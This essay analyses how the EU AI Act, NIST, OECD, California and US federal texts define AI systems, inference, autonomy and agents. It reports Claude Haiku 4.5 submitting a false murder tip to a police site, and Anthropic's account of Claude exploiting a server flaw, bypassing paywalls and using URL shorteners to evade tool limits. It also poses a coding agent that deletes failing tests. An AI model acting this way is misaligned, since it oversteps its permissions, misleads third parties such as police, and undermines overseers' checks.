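Here $p(y)$ is the share of borrowers with outcome $y$, either default or repayment. In the 1,000-loan example, 9% of all borrowers defaulted and the entropy is about 0.44. Separating late payers from the rest lowers the average entropy to about 0.39, a gain of 0.05. The algorithm chooses the division with the largest gain, then divides the resulting groups again until it reaches a stopping rule. For the second scorecard, a person set the bands after studying tables of default rates and kept the characteristics that passed a fixed threshold.

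The results were almost the same. Given a random defaulter and a random non-defaulter, the automated scorecard ranked the defaulter as riskier about 85.2% of the time, and the manual one 85.0%. For minor late payments in the previous two years, both scorecards had the same bands, and their points differed by at most one. Yet Poretschkin places the automated scorecard at level 3 and the manual one at level 1, because the highest-level component determines the grade. If paragraph 42 excludes logistic regression, only one of these nearly identical scorecards is an AI system.

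The grading may also understate the role of data in the manual version. That version still involved inference, but a person did part of it, setting the bands by looking at default rates and trying to improve a statistical score, which is roughly what the algorithm did.

Poretschkin accepts that people can remove a system's capability to infer by replacing the algorithm's bands with their own, but not by merging a few similar ones. Replacing the bands would let a lender avoid the Act with little loss of accuracy. Meinel, Baum and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI systems?*, warn of this kind of regulatory arbitrage, especially when a rule-based system contains the results of statistical or machine-learning methods. A finished scorecard is one example, since a clerk could apply it by hand. They also use COMPAS, an American tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, to show that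 technically simple software can have high-risk results. They propose "limited controllability" as a better sign of an AI system than technical complexity. This would bring the test closer to the reasons for regulating, but somebody would still have to decide how limited the control must be.

### Search without learning

Minimax is a method for choosing a move in a two-player game. Suppose a chess program has two moves, A and B, and the opponent has two replies to each. The program scores the resulting positions with a formula that its programmers wrote, in which higher numbers are better for the program. The replies to A lead to scores of 3 and −2, and the replies to B lead to 1 and 0. The program rates each move by its lowest score, as if the opponent will always pick the reply that is worst for the program. A is therefore worth −2 and B is worth 0, so the program plays B. A real program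 does the same many moves ahead, over millions of positions.

This is a search method, and the Commission lists search methods among the techniques that enable inference. It also meets the ISO definition, since the rules of chess and the scoring formula are premises and the choice of B is the conclusion. The Commission nevertheless excludes it as a classical heuristic, because it says such programs apply predefined rules and do not learn from data. Data Protection Report observes that it isn't clear why this should exclude them when the Commission includes other rule-based systems. The blog's best guess is that the Commission means to exclude "basic" rules and include complex ones, but that would not explain the exclusion of a strong chess program, which is not basic.

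Distinguishing rules that fix an output from rules that a program combines doesn't justify the exclusion either, because nobody told the program to play B in that position. Many strong chess programs now score positions with a neural network trained on data, and this small change would presumably make the excluded program an AI system even if its search stayed the same.

### Sundials and Turing machines

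A more basic objection is that inference does not distinguish AI from other technology. In *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Weitzel examines 100 official definitions from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies and finds that 31% include inference but none defines it. Weitzel argues that if inferring requires conscious reasoning, there is no evidence that any machine does it. If it only requires using a model to derive new information from old, then a cups-to-litres conversion chart, a mercury thermometer and a sundial all infer too.

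The objection works against inference in the use phase, but less well against "infers how to", because a sundial did not derive the relation between shadows and hours from data. People worked that out and built it in. Weitzel describes how machine-learning systems build their own models but doesn't treat this as part of what "infers" means. The objection still partly applies to expert systems, since people worked out their rules too.

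Weitzel also criticizes recital 12's explanation that inference "transcends basic data processing". In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that follows fixed rules to read a symbol on a paper tape, change it, move one space and repeat. He proved that such a machine can carry out any computation a computer can. A large language model is therefore basic data processing repeated a very large number of times, and Weitzel concludes that the EU's test is incoherent.

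A law can distinguish between computations even though they all reduce to simple steps, much as copyright law distinguishes a novel from a shopping list although both consist of letters. The recital also specifies that inference goes beyond basic processing "by enabling learning, reasoning or modelling". Those words are vague enough to cause trouble, as the credit scorecards show, but they are not incoherent. Weitzel would prefer a definition that refers to machine learning, which would be easier to apply but would leave out expert systems. Weitzel accepts that omission if the aim is to regulate the most powerful systems, but a crude system can also do harm by denying people benefits.

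### What the Commission and the courts have settled

For hard cases, the Commission says that nobody should apply the definition mechanically, that each system must be assessed on its own characteristics, and that no exhaustive list is possible. It leaves the final interpretation of the Act to the EU's Court of Justice. This is legally correct but gives a bank's compliance department little help. Poretschkin, citing a 2025 newsletter from the European Central Bank's banking supervisors, reports that both practitioners and regulators remain unsure about logistic regression.

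As of early December 2026, the Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled on the meaning of "infers", and no national regulator seems to have published a decision on it. *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* (Smith, 2026) identifies two references from Bulgaria as apparently the first cases to invoke the Act's substantive provisions. Both concern Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, and Smith thinks neither can succeed on that basis yet.

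In one of them, C-806/24, a telecoms company sued a customer over unpaid bills. Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025) reports the customer's argument that Article 86 covers the company's automatic fee calculation. The court in Sofia referred 17 questions, published in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025), and none concerns the definition of an AI system. The definition could still matter, because a program that multiplies usage by a price looks like basic data processing.

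The other case, C-245/25, comes closer to the definition. It is a dispute between two insurers in which an expert witness relied on software. MLex's *Bulgarian questions on ‘high-risk AI’ reach top EU court* (2026) describes the software as simulating a road accident from data that the expert enters. The first question listed in EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* is whether a "high-risk AI system" includes a program that "generates automated outcomes or uses elements of artificial intelligence". That wording treats automation and AI as alternatives, and the Court could answer that automation alone is not enough. It could also avoid the point by deciding that an expert's software falls outside the high-risk category for courts, whatever technique it uses.

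### What NIST's definition lets in

None of these disputes arises under NIST's definition, because it doesn't require inference. Both of Poretschkin's scorecards fit because they produce predictions, regardless of whether a person or an algorithm chose the income bands. The minimax program fits because it makes decisions, and a program that predicts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average also fits. Even Weitzel's thermometer arguably fits, because the definition covers an "engineered or machine-based system". It is less clear whether a sales dashboard fits. It displays totals and does not predict, recommend or decide anything, but NIST gives those outputs only as examples.

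This breadth would matter more if a legislature copied the wording of NIST's voluntary framework into a binding law. The main remaining limit would be the requirement that a system be "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy".

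## How much autonomy a definition requires

NIST's definition requires autonomy but doesn't set a minimum, so it's unclear which systems, if any, have too little to qualify. In an appendix on how people work with AI, NIST describes arrangements that run "from fully autonomous to fully manual", including one where a person uses the system as an additional opinion. That range describes how people use a system, not the system itself. But if a system in a fully manual arrangement still counts as AI, the requirement excludes almost nothing, and the spreadsheet formula that projects next month's sales still meets the definition.

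### Where each text puts autonomy

NIST took the phrase "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" from the OECD's 2019 definition. The OECD reworded it in 2023 because it could seem to describe one system whose autonomy changes over time. A car that switches between assisting its driver and driving itself would fit that reading, but a spam filter that always works unattended would not. The current wording, that different AI systems "vary in their levels of autonomy", describes AI systems as a group, so it can't exclude any individual system.

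The European Commission calls the level of autonomy a "necessary condition" because the EU made the older phrase about autonomy part of the definition itself. However, the Commission requires only "some reasonable degree" of independence.

The April 2024 draft of the bill that became California's definition of AI did not mention autonomy, according to *AB 2885* (2024), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The committee proposed adding "varies in its level of autonomy" to match international definitions. It explained that AI systems differ in complexity but that a definition should cover them all, so it did not mean to exclude systems with a fixed level of autonomy.

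The same phrase appears in California's *AB 316* (2025), a statute on civil lawsuits. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes the bill as barring defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

### The EU's threshold

Recital 12 of the AI Act explains the phrase "varying levels of autonomy" as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and some capability to operate without human intervention. The European Commission concludes that this requirement excludes only systems designed to work solely under full manual control. A system meets it by generating an output that no human manually controlled or "explicitly and exactly specified", even if a person has to supply every input.

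A translation program easily meets the autonomy requirement, because someone pastes in each sentence and presses a button but nobody tells the program which words to produce. A crane that moves only as its operator moves the levers does not meet it. A pocket calculator seems to meet it, because the person who types 17 × 23 doesn't specify the answer, 391.

If a calculator has enough autonomy to meet the definition, the autonomy condition can't separate AI from ordinary software, and only the word "infers" can. The Commission comes close to admitting this when it writes that autonomy and inference "go hand in hand" and that the capacity to infer is key to a system's autonomy. On that account, any system that infers how to generate an output already has the required independence. It is hard to think of a system that would meet every other element of the definition but lack enough autonomy.

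The amount of autonomy matters more once the Act applies to a system. The Commission tells providers to consider it when they design human oversight and other safeguards, particularly in high-risk areas.

### Why adaptiveness is optional

Recital 12 defines adaptiveness as a capacity for self-learning that lets a system's behaviour change while in use. After adapting, a system may give a different result for the same input. The Commission reads the Act's phrase "may exhibit adaptiveness" as making this capacity optional, so the Act also covers static systems. Requiring continual learning would have excluded many systems, since developers commonly fix a model's weights before release.

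According to the OECD, adaptiveness is worth mentioning because a safety test covers the system as it existed on the day of the test, and later learning can invalidate the result. To be as sure about an adaptive system as about one that doesn't adapt, a regulator would need assurance about every future version, whatever data the system might encounter. The OECD suggests that developers could ease the problem by building automated tests into the adaptation process.

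AI agents make it less clear what counts as adapting, because many save notes about earlier work and read them later. In *Mind the Gap*, a critique of official definitions of agentic AI, Osmond and Jego (2026) object when governments call this learning. The model's weights stay frozen, and the surrounding software only inserts stored text into the next prompt, so they conclude that the system has not changed at all.

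That is right about the model but doubtful about the system, which is what the legal texts define. Suppose a coding agent records that its user didn't mind when it deleted a failing test. A month later, the same request may lead it to delete another one. The same input has then produced a different result if only the user's request counts as input, but not if the stored note counts too. This choice doesn't affect whether the agent is an AI system, and the OECD's concern applies either way, because a test run before the agent wrote the note is weak evidence of what it will do afterwards.

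### One research task at five levels

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting companies' agents by risk, traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. The levels of driving automation are a better-known scale. For AI agents, the framework adopts a scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without its user's involvement.

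Each of their five levels corresponds to a different role for the user. To illustrate the levels, they keep the model, tools, computer and request the same. The request is for the agent to help the user understand generative AI's economic impact in the United States since ChatGPT's release in 2022.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | How the user can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests searches, summarises reports on request and offers code completions | Directs all the work |
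| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan, then reads reports while the user analyses data | Edits the plan and can take over any task |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and carries out the research, asking which literature to explore further | Comments, pauses the agent and requests changes, but can't take over |
| 4 | Approver | Does the research and asks only for log-ins, access keys and confirmation of the report's format | Chooses in advance which actions need approval |
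| 5 | Observer | Delivers a finished report with its own data analysis | Reads the activity log and can switch the agent off |

The levels differ most visibly when something blocks the agent. At level 2, it finds an article behind a paywall and tells the user, who decides to skip it. At level 4, it asks for a password when it reaches a login screen and otherwise ignores articles it can't open. At level 5, it keeps trying or changes its plan.

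All five versions are above the EU's threshold, because even at level 1 the agent writes a summary that the user did not specify word for word.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as separate from both capability and agency, which they take to be the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs in the background all day with nobody watching. A more capable agent with many tools has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action.

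Other researchers do measure autonomy by capability. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) groups tasks by complexity and defines an agent's autonomy as the highest complexity it can handle reliably:

$$\text{autonomy} = \max\{\,k : SR(k) \ge H\,\}$$

Here $SR(k)$ is the agent's success rate on tasks of complexity $k$, and $H$ is a chosen threshold. If an agent succeeds at 90% of tasks at complexity 1, 80% at complexity 2 and 55% at complexity 3, a threshold of 75% gives it an autonomy of 2. Requiring the agent to ask permission before each step would lower its level on the five-role scale but would not necessarily change this score.

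Feng and colleagues don't clearly separate an agent's ability from the role its design leaves the user when they propose a test. In their "assisted evaluation", an agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and it counts as level 5 if it reaches a chosen success rate. If it doesn't, a user helps a little more in each round until it does. This measures how much help the agent needs. A poor agent built to run unattended would fail alone and get a lower level, although its design leaves the user no role.

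Applying the levels to real products also requires judgement. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 products and places chat assistants at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents, which operate websites for their users, at levels 4 and 5. It reports that two browser agents, Browser Use's and Perplexity's Comet, gave users no way to get involved during a task. One product can span most of the scale, with ordinary chat at level 1 and a "deep research" mode at levels 3 to 5. But *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. The two papers may use "fully" differently, since an agent that nobody can interrupt during a task still waits for a person to assign the next one.

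### Autonomy in use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the most detailed figures on how much autonomy people give agents. The company analysed use of Claude Code, its coding agent, where it could follow whole sessions. It also sampled 998,481 tool calls (single steps in which an agent uses a tool) from customers who build their own products on its models, but it could see each of those calls only in isolation.

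Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked before finishing, asking a question or being interrupted by the user. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell slightly. The rise was smooth across model releases, so better models probably weren't the only cause. Anthropic acknowledges that duration is a crude measure of autonomy, because a faster model does the same work in less time.

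Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, but users can turn this off. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Yet experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking every step to watching for trouble. Experienced users may also have been attempting harder tasks, which need more correction.

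Claude rated the sampled tool calls for autonomy and risk on scales from 1 to 10. Routine checks of whether a computer system was working averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory averaged 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. About 73% of calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. The 73% figure is probably too high, because Claude sometimes mistakenly identified human involvement. Some of the riskiest calls may also have been simulations.

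A follow-up, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), examined who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each prompt led to around ten actions on average, with an average of about eight when users kept control of execution and about 16 when Claude controlled planning. The study excluded non-interactive use, where autonomy would probably be highest.

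These results suggest that an agent's level of autonomy is not set only by its developer. Anthropic describes autonomy as a characteristic of a deployment and says it depends on the model, the product and how the user supervises it. Turning off approvals, for example, changes the user's role without changing the software. This does not matter under the EU's definition, which refers to how a system is "designed to operate", because any level above full manual control is enough. A law that attached duties to particular levels would have to specify whether to judge the level by the default setting or the one people use.

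### Whether autonomy is a matter of degree

Osmond and Jego reject the idea of levels of autonomy. They argue that a language model becomes an agent when a developer puts it in a loop, where software carries out the tool calls the model writes and feeds back the results until the task ends. Removing human supervisors from a model that only produces text doesn't create this loop. Osmond and Jego therefore say that a repeated loop differs in kind from a single pass through a model, and they consider the phrase "varying levels of autonomy" a "profound mechanical misunderstanding".

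Reducing supervision doesn't make software an agent. A spam filter can delete emails for years without anyone checking, but it makes one pass through its model for each email, so it has no agent loop despite its autonomy. The EU's and NIST's definitions therefore can't distinguish agents from other software by their level of autonomy.

But loops differ in how long they run. In Anthropic's data, the same coding agent ran for 45 seconds in a typical turn and for more than 45 minutes in a few. Two agents with identical loops can also have different permissions, such as one that can only read a database and one that can erase it.

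How much human approval an agent needs also varies. *HERA* (2026) describes an agent that takes measurements on quantum devices in two modes. In both, the agent writes the measurement code and uses the results, but in one a human operator runs the code and in the other the agent does. During an autonomous run on one device, the agent detected an electrical leak that was growing faster than the voltage, although the voltage was within the safety limits. It stopped and continued only after the operator had judged the leak acceptable, so its autonomy changed within a single experiment.

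Osmond and Jego could reply that only the second mode is autonomous, since they describe autonomy as the absence of a human confirmation step before the software executes a call. Many agents, however, need confirmation for some calls and not for others. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a review of agents for chemistry, proposes a simple measure of this:

$$R_H = \frac{N_{\text{gate}}}{N_{\text{decision}}}$$

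$R_H$ is $N_{\text{gate}}$, the number of points in a workflow where a human must step in, divided by $N_{\text{decision}}$, the number of consequential decisions. Suppose a coding agent runs the same loop under three approval settings and makes 40 such decisions each time. $R_H$ is 1 if the user has to approve all of them, 0.1 if the user has to approve only the four that delete files or send messages, and 0 if no approval is required.

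Osmond and Jego's wording also allows for degrees of autonomy. Their proposed definition of agentic AI requires "minimal human intervention", and they warn that regulators might overlook "Level 3 autonomous agents". Whether a system has a loop with tools is better treated separately from how independently it runs. The EU's drafters considered only independence and accepted almost any degree of it, so the charge that they misunderstood the technology seems unfair. The more serious problem is that regulators cannot use the EU's definition to tell a chatbot from an agent with access to a bank account.

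An assessor can grade how an agent is built as well as how independently it acts. Stein, Cihon and colleagues, in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, score the code that runs an agent by the impact it allows and the oversight it provides. Inspecting code is cheaper and safer than running the agent to see what it does. Inspection can show that the software waits for a click before it makes a payment, but not whether the person clicking has read the request. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that when approval is a formality, an agent has more autonomy than its settings indicate. The paper recommends checking how long people take to approve proposals and how often they edit or reject them. It also suggests planting incorrect proposals, with the resulting actions blocked, to see whether anyone notices.

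## From producing outputs to acting on an environment

The OECD, EU, NIST and California definitions refer only to outputs and their influence on an environment, so they cover an agent's payment only if those terms are broad enough to include actions.

### Predicting, recommending and braking

The AI Act names four types of output. The European Commission describes a prediction as an estimate of an unknown value from known ones, such as energy consumption estimated from smart-meter data and weather forecasts. Content is new material, including text, images and music. A recommendation suggests an action, product or service, and a decision is a choice the system makes that a person used to make.

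The OECD's 2024 memorandum treats types of output as different levels of human involvement, with predictions the least autonomous and decisions the most. For example, a driver-assistance system might predict that some of the pixels in its camera image are a pedestrian, recommend braking, or apply the brakes itself.

To see what separates the three, suppose the system assigns a probability $p$ to there being a pedestrian ahead. Let $C_{\text{hit}}$ be the harm of driving on when somebody is there, and $C_{\text{false}}$ the harm of an emergency stop for nothing. Braking is the better choice when

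$$p\,C_{\text{hit}} > (1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}$$

If a collision is 99 times as bad as a needless stop, the system should recommend braking whenever $p$ is above 0.01. Turning the prediction into a recommendation therefore requires a judgement about how bad each error is. Once the system is connected to the brakes, the recommendation becomes a decision without further calculation.

The Commission makes a similar point about recruitment. Software that suggests a candidate for a manager to evaluate produces recommendations, but if an employer applies them automatically, "they become decisions". Someone who sees only the output can't always tell whether it is a recommendation or a decision.

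Content doesn't fit naturally into this ranking because a draft email, for example, may wait for somebody to send it or may go out automatically. Like the OECD, the Commission accepts that content is technically a form of the other output types.

### Whether the EU and the OECD disagree about predictions

The Commission also says that the four types of output differ in human involvement, and that predictions "require the least human involvement". The OECD, however, calls predictions the least autonomous output. If autonomy means operating without people, the least autonomous output should involve people the most, so the two statements seem to contradict each other.

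The Commission's and the OECD's statements are compatible if they refer to human involvement at different stages. The Commission could mean involvement in producing the prediction, and the OECD could mean involvement in turning the prediction into an effect. The car can estimate that a pedestrian is ahead without human involvement, but if it produces only that estimate, the driver has to act on it.

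This reading doesn't fully resolve the problem in the Commission's text. A recommendation takes no more human help to produce than a prediction does, so on this measure the types wouldn't differ as the Commission says. The Commission also describes a decision as a fully automated process that produces an outcome "without any human intervention", so a prediction can't involve less human intervention than a decision. It seems more likely that the Commission reversed the order. The mistake has little effect on who is covered, because all four types count and the words "such as" leave the list open.

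### What an output has to influence

The Commission gives a robot arm as its example of influence on a physical environment, and says virtual environments include digital spaces, data flows and software ecosystems. The definition requires only that outputs "can" influence an environment, so a program that detects fractures in X-rays qualifies even if the doctor ignores its report.

In its commentary, the Commission goes further than the Act by saying that AI systems "are not passive, but actively impact the environments in which they are deployed". This sentence is probably meant for emphasis. If it were a requirement, it could exclude systems that only inform people, yet the Commission counts text generators among AI systems.

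Almost any output that a person reads can influence a physical environment, because the reader may act on it. A doctor who reads "possible fracture" may order another scan, and a tenant who asks a chatbot about an eviction notice may stay in the flat because of the answer. This part of the definition therefore probably excludes few useful programs, if any.

Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the clause captures "exactly what distinguishes agents from generative models that merely produce text", meaning the capacity to change things outside the system with tools. Agents do meet the requirement in this way, but the clause doesn't distinguish them from other AI systems, because every AI system has to meet it. A plain text generator can do so without tools, since the Act lists "content" among the outputs that can influence an environment.

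### Influence through a reader

The distinction Nannini and colleagues have in mind is still real. Their examples include customer-service agents that look up orders, write replies and process refunds. If a customer complains that a kettle arrived broken, one system might notify an employee that the order qualifies for a €40 refund. Another might send the payment service an instruction that refunds the customer. The legal definitions treat the two systems alike because both outputs can influence an environment.

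An employee who has to approve each refund might notice that the customer already received one last week. When the software issues refunds without approval, it has to catch such problems itself, and it can repeat a mistake across thousands of orders before anyone looks at the accounts.

Indirect influence can still be more serious than direct action. A chatbot that persuades somebody to stop taking a necessary medicine does more harm than an agent that renames the wrong file. This is a reason for a general definition to cover both, but the distinction still matters because a safeguard such as a spending limit works only on a system that can spend money.

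### One pass through an agent's loop

Feng and colleagues use "tools" to mean the software that lets an agent carry out actions and modify its environment. Their examples of actions are fetching information from a website and clicking a button for the user. Fetching a page usually changes nothing outside the agent, while clicking a button may place an order. Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* likewise separates fetching data from "actions with side effects", such as sending an email or updating a record.

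A calendar makes a simple example. Anthropic's *Build a tool-using agent*, a tutorial, begins with a program whose only tool creates calendar events. Suppose a user asks such a program to arrange a meeting with a colleague, Priya, at ten on Tuesday. Following Anthropic's description of the loop, this is what happens:

1. The scaffold sends the model the user's instruction, along with a description of the calendar tool and the details it needs, such as a title and a start time.
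2. The model generates a structured piece of text containing the tool's name and those details. This is the tool call. The model also signals that it has stopped in order to use a tool.
3. The scaffold extracts the details and runs the calendar software, which adds the meeting. Only now has anything changed in the environment.
4. The scaffold sends the result back to the model together with the conversation so far. The result might be a confirmation, or an error message saying that the date is invalid.
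5. The model generates its next output. If this is another tool call, perhaps with a corrected date, the scaffold runs that too. Otherwise the loop ends, usually with a message to the user.

In symbols, let $h_t$ be the conversation at step $t$ and $e_t$ the state of the environment. Then

$$o_t = M(h_t), \qquad (e_{t+1},\, r_t) = X(e_t,\, o_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = (h_t,\, o_t,\, r_t)$$

Here $M$ is the model, $o_t$ its output, $X$ the scaffold with its tools, and $r_t$ the result that comes back. The environment appears only in the middle equation. Anthropic writes, "The model never runs anything on its own."

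A tool call is therefore only text until the scaffold executes it. A developer could replace $X$ with a version that returns a booking confirmation without changing the calendar. The model cannot detect the replacement if the result is the same, because it receives only the tool's description and result, not the code. Developers can use such replacements to test an agent without letting it affect anything real.

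A definition based on outputs can cover agents without mentioning action. When an agent adds an entry to a calendar, the tool call is an output, and the new entry is its influence on a virtual environment. The call's place among the EU's four output types depends on the scaffold. If the scaffold executes the call immediately, the choice of tool and time is a decision, whereas if the user must approve it first, the same text is closer to a recommendation, by the Commission's reasoning about recruitment software.

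The agent also meets the definition if we draw the boundary around the model and scaffold together. This boundary fits the laws better, since they define a system and not a model. The calendar entry is then the output, and it influences the environment by leading Priya to turn up on Tuesday.

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) quotes an official answer in which the Commission says that an agent contains at least a general-purpose AI model and constitutes an AI system because it usually has "some form of interface". A chat window is also an interface, so this reasoning doesn't depend on tools and applies equally to a chatbot that can only reply.

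California has further blurred the distinction between models and systems. A 2025 state law, quoted in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), uses nearly the same wording as AB 2885 but applies it to an "artificial intelligence model", which it defines as a kind of "system". A model can't add anything to a calendar without a scaffold, but the definition doesn't require that ability. NIST's newer description of AI agents, by contrast, depends on whether a system changes external state.

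### "Options for information or action"

Unlike the OECD, EU, NIST and California definitions, the American federal definition contains the word "action". It appears in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the U.S. Code, in the *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024) chapter. Its first sentence follows the OECD's 2019 wording. According to its second sentence, AI systems perceive environments, model them and "formulate options for information or action".

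This is closer to Russell and Norvig's textbook agent, but mainly on the input side, because a system that perceives its environment has something like sensors. The other texts mention at most input, which could be a single uploaded spreadsheet.

On the output side, the system only has to formulate options. A driver-assistance system could meet this requirement by listing braking, swerving and continuing, with the likely result of each, even if it had no connection to the brakes. It wouldn't have to propose an action either, because options for "information" are enough. That awkward phrase presumably refers to choices about what to tell people.

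The first sentence partly fills the gap, since "decisions" covers choosing and "influencing" covers the effect. But NIST's definition also uses those words, so they don't bring the federal text any closer to agency than NIST's.

The definition also leaves unclear whether its second sentence is part of the legal test. That sentence says that AI systems perceive "real and virtual environments", and a chatbot that receives only typed text arguably perceives no real environment. Congress is very unlikely to have meant to exclude such chatbots. The better reading is that the first sentence defines the term, because it says what artificial intelligence "means", and that the second describes how such systems typically work. On that reading, the word "action" makes the definition sound more like a description of an agent but doesn't change which systems it covers.

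President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI adopted this definition and added two that fit agents better. It defined an AI model as a component that produces outputs from inputs, and an AI system as any software, hardware, tool or other utility "that operates in whole or in part using AI". The definition of an AI system would include the scaffold and the calendar tool. President Trump has since revoked the order.

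### A false tip to the police

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July 2026 Anthropic had its AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about open homicide cases. Claude filled in the form, said it might have information about one of the murders, and submitted it.

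Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, 81 days after the submission, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police had not known about the tip because the website never forwarded it to them. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) followed two days later and sorts such behaviour into four categories. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions on data behind a token or a fee, used URL-shortening services to get past the limits of a web-fetching tool, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. That seems fair for the police tip, although the outcome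 might have been different if the website had not marked it as spam.

The table matches each part of the incident with the words that describe it.

| What happened | OECD 2023 and EU | California | NIST | US Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic asked for example tasks | "explicit or implicit objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" | "a given set of objectives" | "human-defined objectives" |
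| Claude received a web page | "the input it receives" | "the input it receives" | none | "perceive real and virtual environments" |
| Claude worked out what to enter | "infers" | "infer" | none | "use model inference to formulate options" |
| Claude wrote the tip | "content" | "outputs" | "outputs" | none that clearly fits |
| Claude submitted the tip | "decisions" | "outputs" | "decisions" | "decisions" |
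| The website stored the tip | "can influence physical or virtual environments" | "can influence physical or virtual environments" | "influencing real or virtual environments" | "influencing real or virtual environments" |

The federal phrase "human-defined objectives" fits the system least well. People at Anthropic set the general objective of inventing and performing tasks, but Claude generated the particular task that involved a murder case. The federal definition still covers the system if the general objective is enough.

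Of the terms in these texts, "decisions" comes closest to describing the submission. The Commission's explanation of the term fits well, since the system produced an outcome in its surroundings without human intervention. The federal word "action" fits less well than it first appears to, because Claude did more than formulate the option of contacting the police.

Storing the tip is enough to count as influence, because it changed a database, which is part of a virtual environment. The incident apparently had no effect on the investigation itself, but a tip of this kind could have sent detectives to question the wrong person, which also matters under the wording with "can".

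Osmond and Jego object that the AI Act puts agents into a catch-all category, and that a developer can't foresee the steps an agent will take between its instructions and its goal. The police tip only partly supports the second objection. Anthropic could hardly have predicted that Claude would reach this particular website, but it could have foreseen that a model instructed to perform tasks on random live web pages would eventually find a form, possibly one that goes to the police.

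If Claude had written the same false tip in a chat window with no tools, all of these definitions would still have covered the system. A person would then have had to copy the text to the police website and submit it. Fortune describes another case from Anthropic's report in which Claude's only error was submitting forms on a government website instead of stopping before submission. The general definitions have no separate term for this last step.

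## Technical tests of whether a system is an agent

Computer scientists have devised several tests for whether a system is an agent, but the tests give different results even for a thermostat. The stricter tests also require information that a regulator rarely has.

### Why a thermostat counts

Russell and Norvig's agent function, $f: P^* \to A$, takes everything an agent has perceived so far and returns an action. A thermostat perceives temperatures, and its actions are to have the heating on or off. Suppose it turns the heating on below 19 °C, turns it off above 21 °C, and otherwise leaves it alone. Then

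$$f(18, 20) = \text{on}, \qquad f(22, 20) = \text{off}$$

The latest reading is 20 in both cases, but the earlier readings and the resulting actions differ. The thermostat has a sensor, an actuator and a function that connects them, so it meets the textbook definition of an agent.

Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, point out that if an environment is whatever supplies input and receives output, every program is an agent under Russell and Norvig's definition. Russell and Norvig might not have objected, since they called the concept "a tool for analyzing systems, not an absolute characterization". But a law that gives agents special treatment must distinguish them from other software.

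Franklin and Graesser's own definition requires an autonomous agent to be part of an environment, sense it and act on it over time, pursue its own agenda, and thereby affect what it will sense later. A payroll program fails because it runs once and then waits for someone to restart it, and because its output doesn't normally affect its next input. An ordinary spell checker fails for the same reasons, but one that corrects text while the author types might qualify.

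The condition that an agent's output must affect its later input works fairly well for modern software. A spam filter has little effect on which emails arrive next, so it probably isn't an agent, although it is an AI system under EU law. A coding agent qualifies because its scaffold returns the result of each tool call to the model. A chatbot is harder to classify. Its answer influences the user's next message, but it is idle between messages, as the payroll program is between runs.

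A thermostat still qualifies as an agent because the heating it turns on changes its next temperature reading. Franklin and Graesser accept this and admit that their category is too broad to be very useful without further requirements.

### Predicting behaviour from a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed looking at which kind of explanation works best. An observer who takes the "physical stance" predicts a system's behaviour from its construction and the laws of physics, while one who takes the "intentional stance" treats it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain its curved path. But "it wants to win" is a much shorter description of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, than a list of its neural network's weights.

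Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this idea into a calculation. They describe a "device" by a rule that maps its history to its next output, and an "agent" by a goal that it pursues with occasional mistakes. The observer starts with even odds and records the outputs $y$ that the system produces in response to inputs $x$. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(\text{agent} \mid x, y) = \frac{M_g(y \mid x)}{M_g(y \mid x) + M_d(y \mid x)}$$

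$M_g$ is the average probability of those outputs over a list of candidate goals, and $M_d$ is the average over a list of candidate rules. Both averages give more weight to candidates that the observer considered more plausible beforehand.

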